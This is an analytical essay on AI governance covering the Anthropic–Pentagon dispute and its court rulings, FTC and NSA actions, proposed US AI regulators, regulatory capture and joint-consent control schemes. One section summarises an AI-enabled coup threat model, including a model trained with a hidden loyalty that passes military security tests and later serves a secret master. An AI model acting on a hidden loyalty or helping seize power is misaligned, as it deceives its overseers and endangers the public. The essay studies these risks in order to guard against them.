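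A supplier is well placed to make the point about reliability, because it knows how its product fails. The point about surveillance is more political, and legislators should settle it, because a company's contract terms are a poor substitute for a law. But Anthropic wasn't stopping the Pentagon from doing anything with other companies' models, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Replacing Claude would take months, which gave Anthropic some leverage in the meantime, but hardly a veto over military operations. The government was entitled to switch suppliers, as both Anthropic and the California court accepted. It was harder to settle whether the government could also punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

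### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, writing that the reasons given for the label appeared to be "pretextual" and the real motive "unlawful retaliation" (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made that finding final.

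Lin relied heavily on officials' own writing. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned of back doors, a claim the government later abandoned. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. Lin thought officials who feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating with the company, or later discussed working with it on its new Mythos model.

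The federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case and decided 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a broader statute and also read the Pentagon's motives differently:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a "supply chain risk" | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
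| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Anthropic's right to respond | It should have had a chance beforehand | A prompt chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | First label and the ban on contractors' dealings struck down | Second label stands |

For the Washington majority, the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the passages in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic may have no off switch for Claude, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The judges also pointed to an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture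 of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin had given the same episode little weight because Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

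The majority has a point about buyers, since a soldier whose software refuses an order is in danger whatever the programmer's motives. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading almost any AI supplier could be a supply chain risk, and the Secretary can choose which of them to label. Jean Tirole's warning that people can sell whatever discretion they hold applies here, because a defence secretary could withhold the label in exchange for obedience. The Pentagon could have taken the narrower step of ending its own contracts without labelling the company a supply chain risk.

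The California ruling did not undo the Washington one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In late November Morse thought the judges would probably agree to, because the full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The government was likely to appeal against the California ruling as well, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*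 (2026).

### Subpoenas from the FTC

In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

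The inquiry has a legitimate purpose, because AI companies sell their products partly on claims about safety, and a company that knows its claims are false is deceiving its customers. The FTC can also compel evidence, whereas embedded evaluators see only what a company has agreed to show them.

An investigation can also hurt a company without finding anything. Anthropic said this one could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An official who disliked a company's politics could threaten a long inquiry to get such changes, even if they didn't make the models safer. There is no public evidence that this has happened. OpenAI received a subpoena even though it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which counts against a campaign aimed only at Anthropic. A better test will be whether the FTC treats similar conduct by the two companies the same way.

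### The NSA's request

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's secret communications and intercepts those of foreign powers. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

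A pause before publication might protect many people. Banks, hospitals and governments rely on encryption that takes years to replace, and a published attack could reach criminals before the repairs were finished. But an agency that intercepts communications also benefits from weaknesses that nobody else knows about. If a small team shared its discoveries only with the NSA, the agency could request the same pause to delay a repair and keep reading other people's messages, and the public would have no way of knowing.

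On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favoured careful disclosure over slower research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

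The companies could refuse this request more easily than an order, and they appear to have refused at least part of it. But the government making the request had blacklisted Anthropic nine months earlier for refusing a different agency. A smaller company might have found it safer to comply.

### Power without many helpers

*AI-enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much more serious abuse than pressure on a supplier. It starts from the premise behind Amodei's fear of too few "fingers on the button", that the risk of soldiers or officials refusing to help can stop a coup before it starts. Once AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, the paper argues, a very small group could seize power without them, even in an established democracy.

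The simplest way to seize power with AI is to replace soldiers and officials with systems that openly obey one leader. Someone at an AI company could instead train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it passes the military's security tests and later acts for whoever it secretly serves. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, building up power until nobody could resist.

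Heads of state are especially well placed to make military AI openly loyal to themselves. They already command the armed forces, so they can order them to adopt AI and cite national security to keep the details secret. An executive at an AI company with the same ambition would first have to deceive the army, but a head of state doesn't have to disguise the system's loyalty, because a military system is supposed to obey the commander-in-chief.

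Anthropic's two limits cover shooting people and spying on them, work in which human refusal has mattered a great deal. None of this is evidence that anyone at the Pentagon was planning a coup, and Parnell, in a statement, denied any interest in either use. But the contract clause would still have been in place under later officials, whose intentions nobody can know.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, audit their models for hidden loyalties, and share their most powerful systems with several independent parties. They recommend that governments supervise frontier projects more closely, buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, and adopt principles for their own use of AI so that official systems serve the law and not an individual.

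The Pentagon dispute exposes a weakness in that last proposal. At the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised its concerns. If each of four suppliers had a one in five chance of agreeing to some abusive use (the figures are invented), a government that needed only one willing supplier would have a 59 per cent chance of finding one. If the job required all four systems to cooperate, the chance would fall to about one in 600. Having several suppliers protects the public from a hidden loyalty in one company's model, but it stops a determined government only if the systems can block one another. The calculation also assumes that the suppliers decide independently, but after seeing what happened to Anthropic they might all give in.

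A rule that AI systems must obey the law has a similar gap, because someone has to decide whether a particular order is lawful. The rule sounds compatible with "all lawful uses", but Hegseth's position leaves that decision to officials, who would be giving the orders in a seizure of power. A model that refused orders it judged illegal would be a useful safeguard, but it might also count as a supply chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute.

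### Elections, courts and a free press

The usual reply is that governments are still safer than companies because they face voters, judges and journalists, while Anthropic's trustees answer mostly to one another. The litigation supports this up to a point. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay. Users who disliked Meta's January 2025 overhaul had no such remedy, and the Oversight Board could not have provided one.

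The courts were much more cautious when the government could cite a war. In April, during the conflict with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchasing in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That may have been sensible in a contract dispute, but a leader who wanted to abuse military AI would also claim an emergency, and would have good reason to expect the same deference.

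Lin could establish a motive partly because the president and the defence secretary had announced it on social media. Officials who wanted to punish a critic could learn from this and write a memo citing contract terms instead. The D.C. Circuit accepted that kind of explanation even though the posts were on record.

Anthropic was able to sue because it had lawyers, money and an obvious injury. It expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full ban survived, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers had contacted it. People under secret surveillance can't easily sue, because they may never learn of it. Neither ruling restored the two limits, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The courts therefore did more to protect a company's right to criticise the government than to protect the public from the uses the company had objected to.

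Journalists covered the dispute closely, but they depend on people willing to talk. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic largely for making its case in public. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that such treatment could discourage professional debate about the technology. If it does, reporters and voters will hear less about the next dispute. Elections also happen only every few years, and much of the evidence voters would need is classified.

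These checks still make today's government more accountable than any of the companies. However, they depend on human cooperation, which advanced AI could remove. Courts rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their rulings. If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced those people, the leader could ignore rulings against them. So the reply is much stronger for a government that uses AI to assist its staff than for one that uses it to replace them.

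### What officials can do and who can stop them

The Pentagon can exclude a supplier on its own and hear the supplier's objections afterwards. That is dangerous for the company, but an official who misuses this power doesn't gain control of Claude. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act was more worrying for the public, because carrying it out would have given the government control of a powerful model without the developer's consent.

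Officials have little to gain financially from leniency towards Anthropic. They are tempted instead to misuse their power, since a compliant supplier gives them capabilities that others would withhold and leaves them with fewer public critics. Leniency could still result from a bargain in which a developer gives the military whatever it wants and regulators scrutinize the developer less. The FTC's subpoena to OpenAI is some evidence against such a bargain so far.

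Voters can replace a president, who can dismiss a defence secretary, and Congress can impeach either of them. Judges can reverse a decision but can't remove whoever made it. The companies have no such power over their overseers. This is an advantage over almost every private arrangement, in which the developer chooses, pays or grants access to the people who check it.

Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's approval to train and sell models, and it continued to do both. The label restricted where the government and its contractors could use Claude, but it was not an assessment of whether Claude was safe for anyone else. Bills before Congress would create a regulator to make that assessment. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, it would have had the same commercial incentive to take risks with the public, and officials would have had one fewer supplier able to refuse them.

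## A public regulator with the power to block a model

Several bills before Congress would let a federal regulator block a dangerous AI model. The United States has tried this kind of regulation before, with nuclear power, and at first it put the same officials in charge of promoting the technology and making it safe.

### The commission with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the US nuclear programme, including its bombs. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and told the commission both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to license its plants. Any safety demand the five commissioners made could raise the price of the reactors they were supposed to promote.

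In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's own expert committee wrote in a letter that it did not know enough to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld the letter and issued a construction permit. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court backed the commission, partly because it could still refuse an operating licence once the plant was finished. That safeguard is weak, because a regulator that has let a company build a reactor will find it hard to stop the company from running it. The commission did license Fermi 1, and in October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

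The commission had tried a mild remedy in 1961, when it moved its regulatory staff out from under the manager who ran its promotional programmes, but both groups still answered to the same five commissioners. In hearings that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the emergency cooling rules the commission was defending. Congress did little to check the commission, because the joint committee that supervised it was also one of nuclear power's strongest supporters.

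In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and promotion of nuclear power went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. The president appoints the NRC's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. Members serve staggered five-year terms, and by law the president can dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

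Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) removed its regulators' official duty to promote nuclear power, but many of them moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and kept their old habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

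A later case is harder to blame on the AEC. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but then let it run until mid-February. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general found that the staff had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

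Other critics think the NRC is too strict. A regulator takes the blame for an accident but not for the benefits lost when it refuses a license, so it may be tempted to refuse too often. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that its licensing should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits. An AI regulator would face the same temptation, and its refusals could delay useful medicines as well as dangerous models.

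### What the new bills would allow

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against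 third parties.

The SAFE draft is also the first of these bills to address the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building their models. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

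Dario Amodei's plan, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, overlaps with both bills. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He opposes a general pause, but under his plan the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The European Union already has a regulator with some of these powers, the AI Office. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

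| | Who tests models | When the government can step in | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Before release | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external use | Block a model or limit the growth of capabilities |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | During development | Block training |
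| EU AI Office | The office or experts the Commission appoints | Mainly once a model is on the European market | Make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The timing of these powers matters because a developer that asks for approval just before release has already spent the money on training, much as the owners of Fermi 1 had already built their reactor. It may also have used the model internally for months, with the risks that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The SAFE draft handles this better than the MONITOR Act because its evaluators would arrive before internal use. Amodei's plan would let the government act even earlier.

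Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it. OpenAI's documents leave open whether a model needs its safety committee's approval in the same way. An overworked regulator under the Act would either delay safe models or approve models without examining them closely. The SAFE draft gives the regulator a power to block instead, so a model that nobody has time to examine may go ahead.

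Hashim and colleagues call delay the SAFE draft's biggest weakness, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. For the first year and a half, one official could halt models without most of the standards and evaluators meant to guide that decision.

### The licensing system that already exists

The Trump administration already runs what amounts to a licensing system, so rejecting all of these bills would not satisfy someone who distrusts regulators. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the president's executive order on AI rests on broad discretion and tries to avoid both ordinary rulemaking and the courts. In October the administration had not yet published its framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other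 things, which models it covered. An ethics watchdog had sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

The current informal approach may be the worst arrangement for the public, because officials can favour or punish a company without giving reasons, and nobody outside can check whether they are being strict. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach. That would be an improvement even if the officials stayed the same, because a statute at least gives companies and courts a published rule to hold them to.

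### Who would run the regulator

The president appoints the Commerce Secretary, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the Secretary at will. Under an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, the Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A regulator with that chain of command could hardly refuse a president who wanted a model released before an election or a critic's model blocked.

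CAISI has had little protection from a change of administration. The government created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the next administration changed its name and mission statement, MeriTalk reports. Putting CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish it or change its purpose, but the Secretary could still replace its director.

The Commerce Department also has a conflict much like the AEC's. Its main job is to help American business grow. In July 2025 President Trump told it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. A month later the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, and the department manages that stake. A Secretary who blocked a leading American model would be holding back a product that the department was promoting abroad. The AEC's internal separation of 1961 failed to solve this problem, and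 a separate office within Commerce would probably fail for the same reason.

Other proposals would give the power to departments other than Commerce. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Either department would have less reason than Commerce to promote AI sales. But the president could dismiss its head just as easily, so neither proposal would do much to protect the regulator from political pressure.

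The EU's AI Office is also open to political pressure. The Commission chooses the office's leaders, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission but not the head of the office. Some of the office's units promote AI research and innovation while others enforce the law. A Commission worried about falling behind America and China could pressure the enforcers to be lenient without telling them to break any rule.

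### Forty people to watch five companies

A regulator's staff can be honest and still know too little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that release approval has real force only if CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

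Proposed funding has been small. The American Leadership in AI Act, a separate proposal, would give CAISI $10 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Placing a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, at each of five developers would take 30 of them. The remaining ten would have to write the standards, handle appeals and examine every other developer.

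Fees could raise much more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Unlike the factories in Gujarat, a nuclear plant owner can't withhold its fee or choose another overseer, and Congress decides how much the NRC may spend. AI developers could pay for their oversight on the same terms.

Pay is harder to fix, because most federal salaries stop below $200,000 a year and AI companies pay good researchers several times that. Many evaluators may therefore hope to join one. American law makes senior officials wait a year before contacting their former agency on someone else's behalf, but it mostly lets them take industry jobs. A two-year ban on evaluators working for any company they had evaluated would be stronger, but would put off some of the best candidates. Paying evaluators much more, at least while the ban lasts, seems worth the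 cost when there are only a few dozen of them.

Government evaluators inside companies may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. The NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it normally moves them within seven years. AI evaluators would need shorter postings because the field changes quickly.

### Whom the courts protect

American courts can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or breaks the law, unless Congress has said otherwise. The SAFE draft's sponsors promise "due process" as well as civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies can challenge the European Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

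Even a good court may be too slow. If a lawsuit takes a year and a new model stays ahead of its competitors for four months, a company that wins has still lost most of the benefit of releasing the model. An official could therefore do a lot of damage with an order that a court would later overturn. Strict deadlines would help, such as requiring the regulator to justify an emergency halt to a judge within two weeks.

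Courts also tend to hear from only one side. A company that can't release its model has an obvious injury and good lawyers, but people endangered by a careless approval usually can't prove an injury until it is too late. The regulator then learns that only strict decisions lead to lawsuits. The unions in the Fermi case could at least bring their objections because the Atomic Energy Act gave people with an interest in a licence the right to a hearing. An AI law could give a similar right to states or public interest groups, with access to secret evidence under a judge's supervision.

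### How much capture there is already

There is little evidence on capture in AI policy, and most of it concerns influence before any regulator exists. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers took up, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

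These interviews show what well-informed people suspected in 2024, before Congress had anything like the current bills. Seventeen people are too few to measure how common capture is, and an expert can see a company lobbying without knowing whether the lobbying changed anyone's mind.

American agencies must usually invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments from companies and others on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, used a language model to extract the sources each one cited, and sorted the commenters into six groups.

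The study found little support in the comments for one theory of capture, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. All the groups cited their own work, and a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

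That is mildly reassuring, but the study measured what commenters supplied, not what regulators believed. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research which found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Their own study dropped very short comments, which made up about three-quarters of the total and came mostly from individuals. Comments also leave out meetings, phone calls and job offers, and a company can tell a regulator privately what its unreleased model can do without citing any source.

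### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He means that leading companies want rules that will keep smaller ones out. This suspicion has a long history. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article argues that a few large companies gain a lot from a bad rule, while most other people each lose too little to fight it.

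The industry's history gives Sacks some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI was openly calling for licences for powerful models several years ago. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest AI companies "clamoring for regulation", though a suspicious reader could take their eagerness as a warning.

The companies that support these bills could gain from them even though, as defenders usually reply, the bills would bind those companies too. Amodei, for instance, is asking for a government that could block Anthropic's own training runs. Suppose that complying costs every developer $100 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $500 million. The larger company might willingly pay that amount if the rule forced the smaller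 one out of the market.

A better test is how each rule would affect the leader's lead. Suppose one company is three months ahead, and anyone whose model is much stronger than the existing best must wait 75 days before using it to build the next one. The followers can keep working during the wait, so the leader loses most of its advantage. A limit on everyone's rate of growth would instead keep the leader in front, because no newcomer could legally overtake it. Sacks's charge therefore fits the growth limits in the SAFE draft better than the wait Amodei proposed, provided the wait works this way. Exempting companies far behind the frontier would remove much of the problem in both cases.

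Industry opinion is also divided. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, complained that the audits in the Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacks's own profession invests in start-ups, which would rather not pay for compliance. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared the opposite kind of capture, in which companies get weak rules or none. Sacks is right to look for rules that protect incumbents, but his charge is a reason to rewrite particular clauses rather than leave the companies unregulated.

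### Which safeguards are worth having

Taking the regulator out of Commerce looks like the most valuable change, because it costs little and the AEC's record shows the harm in having one agency both promote and regulate an industry. A new agency would take time to build, a serious drawback when the SAFE draft is already slow. Congress could start with CAISI and move it out of Commerce by a fixed date.

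Regulators can no longer count on fixed terms to protect them from dismissal, though a fixed term still makes a dismissal more conspicuous. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without citing any of the grounds the law requires. That year the Supreme Court let the president's dismissals at other independent agencies take effect while lawsuits over them continued.

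Published reasons are harder for a president to take away, and they help others check the regulator. If the Atomic Energy Commission had published its experts' letter in 1956, it would have had to explain why it was ignoring their advice. Some evidence about an AI model will have to stay secret, but the regulator could still publish its decision, the standard it applied and any disagreement among its staff.

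This also has a drawback. *Law Proofing the Future* warns of ossification, in which rulemaking procedures become so burdensome that agencies stop updating their rules and rely on informal guidance instead. It favors leaving most new technology to general law and the courts. That works for harms that happen often and to people who can sue, but a court can't award damages to the victims of a large enough catastrophe. A sensible compromise would be to require full reasons for each decision to block or approve a model, while letting the regulator update its technical tests quickly.

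State laws offer another safeguard, because California could still be strict if the federal regulator became lenient. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Companies would face more paperwork and perhaps conflicting orders, but they would have to win over several overseers instead of one.

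### A veto without the controls

The regulator in these bills could stop a product on its own, and under the SAFE draft it could also control how fast a company improves its models. Neither power would let it run a model itself, but an official could still sell a favourable decision or use a delay to punish a critic. Government evaluators inside companies add a less obvious risk, because they would learn what unreleased models can do, and other parts of the government might want to use those abilities. The law should forbid evaluators from sharing access or findings for any purpose except safety.

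The regulator's staff would have little to gain from leniency except a better job later. Their political superiors would have more to gain, because a booming AI industry helps a president win elections and brings in donations. They could also gain from misusing the power to block models, since a company that needs approval for every release has a strong reason to do what the White House wants.

The president could remove the regulator's leaders, and voters could remove the president. The developer had no such power, but it could appeal to the president, and a president who agreed could replace the Secretary within a day.

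The MONITOR Act would let a developer train a model and use it internally without the regulator's approval, but not release it. The SAFE draft would close most of that gap once its main provisions took effect. Neither bill could stop a developer in another country from building the same model, and officials will hear that argument whenever they consider blocking one.

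## Requiring builders and overseers to agree

A regulator that can refuse a release shares control of that step, while the developer controls the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's remedy for moral hazard would share control of everything the system does. In the wiki entry where he warned about temptation among overseers, he considers a "Task AGI", which does particular jobs for people and has no wider mission of its own. He suggests that the programmers and the overseers should both have to agree on a task before the system carries it out.

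He adds that the rule has to hold in practice. If the overseers could redevelop the technology within a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' consent would be a formality. The overseers' consent would also be a formality if the programmers could secretly build a second copy.

### The arithmetic of two keys

An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of joint consent. Suppose the builder and the overseer would each misuse the system with probability 0.10, independently of each other. If the builder alone commands the system, the risk of misuse is 0.10. Giving command to the overseer instead only transfers the risk, which stays at 0.10. If either side can act alone, the public is safe only when both are honest, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the risk rises to 0.19. If both must agree, the risk falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

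Requiring both sides to agree also stops some good actions, because honest people sometimes say no. If each side blocks a good action 20 per cent of the time, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of good actions go ahead. Compared with letting one side decide alone, requiring agreement removes nine-tenths of the risk and a fifth of the benefit.

| Who has to approve | Chance of misuse | Good actions that go ahead |
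|---|---|---|
| One side, whichever it is | 10% | 80% |
| Either side | 19% | 96% |
| Both sides, independent | 1% | 64% |
| Both sides, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 72% |
| Any two of three independent key-holders | 2.8% | 90% |
| Any three of five independent key-holders | 0.9% | 94% |

Builder and overseer are unlikely to be independent. They may share friends, funders or a president, and a war would put both under the same pressure. If each would misuse the system with probability p, and the correlation between them is ρ, the chance that both would is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. An overseer facing a builder who would misuse the system would then do the same 55 per cent of the time, instead of the 10 per cent expected if they were independent. Capture weakens the safeguard in this way, because a captured overseer can still refuse but agrees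 whenever the builder wants to act.

The calculation also assumes that two dishonest parties want the same thing. A chief executive and a defence secretary who each hoped to rule the country would probably veto each other, so the figure of 0.01 may be too high for a seizure of power. But it may be too low for abuses that enrich them both.

Requiring three of five keys looks better than requiring two of two in both columns, but only if the five key-holders are independent. It also means that no single key-holder has a veto. If overseers held three of the five keys, they could command the system without the builder, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to prevent.

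### Vetoes and commands

A veto lets its holder stop others from using the system but, unlike a power to command, does not let the holder use it. The worst an abusive veto-holder can do alone is therefore to withhold something useful.

The American government came close to holding such a veto in June 2026. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, at the administration's request, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

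Officials could keep these models from customers, but that did not let them direct what the models did. Choosing the customers still gives officials more power than a veto does. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives its users an advantage, and an official who controls the list of approved users decides who gets that advantage.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the parties don't agree. Requiring everyone's approval for each large training run lets the most cautious party decide, while requiring it for each new restriction lets the least cautious party decide. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes treaties that computer chips would enforce. In its basic design, all the participating powers must sign any change to the rules, so the group accepts as much risk as its most risk-tolerant member. Yudkowsky's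 version avoids this problem because the system does nothing until both sides approve.

### Locks that need more than one key

Banks and armies have long used joint consent. According to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, the practice began with the protection of valuables and later spread to nuclear weapons, casinos and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Computer administrators also use it for sensitive commands, which run only after two authorised people approve them.

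Cryptography can enforce the same rule without a guard or a vault. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. A computer picks a random digit, say 4, for the builder and gives the overseer 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. (If the sum is more than 9, only its last digit counts.) The builder's 4 reveals nothing about the secret, since the overseer's digit could be anything. *Blind Justice* (2018) uses this method, called secret sharing, to split people's sensitive data between a company that trains a model and its regulator.

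Secret sharing also works with a threshold. To let any two of three people recover the number 5, draw a line that starts at a height of 5 and rises by a random amount, say 3, at each step. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 8, 11 and 14, and each person gets one of these points. Any two people can draw the line through their points and trace it back to 5, but one person can't, because any number of lines pass through a single point. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the secret. *CryptGPU* (2021) applies a two-of-three scheme to training and running neural networks on graphics chips.

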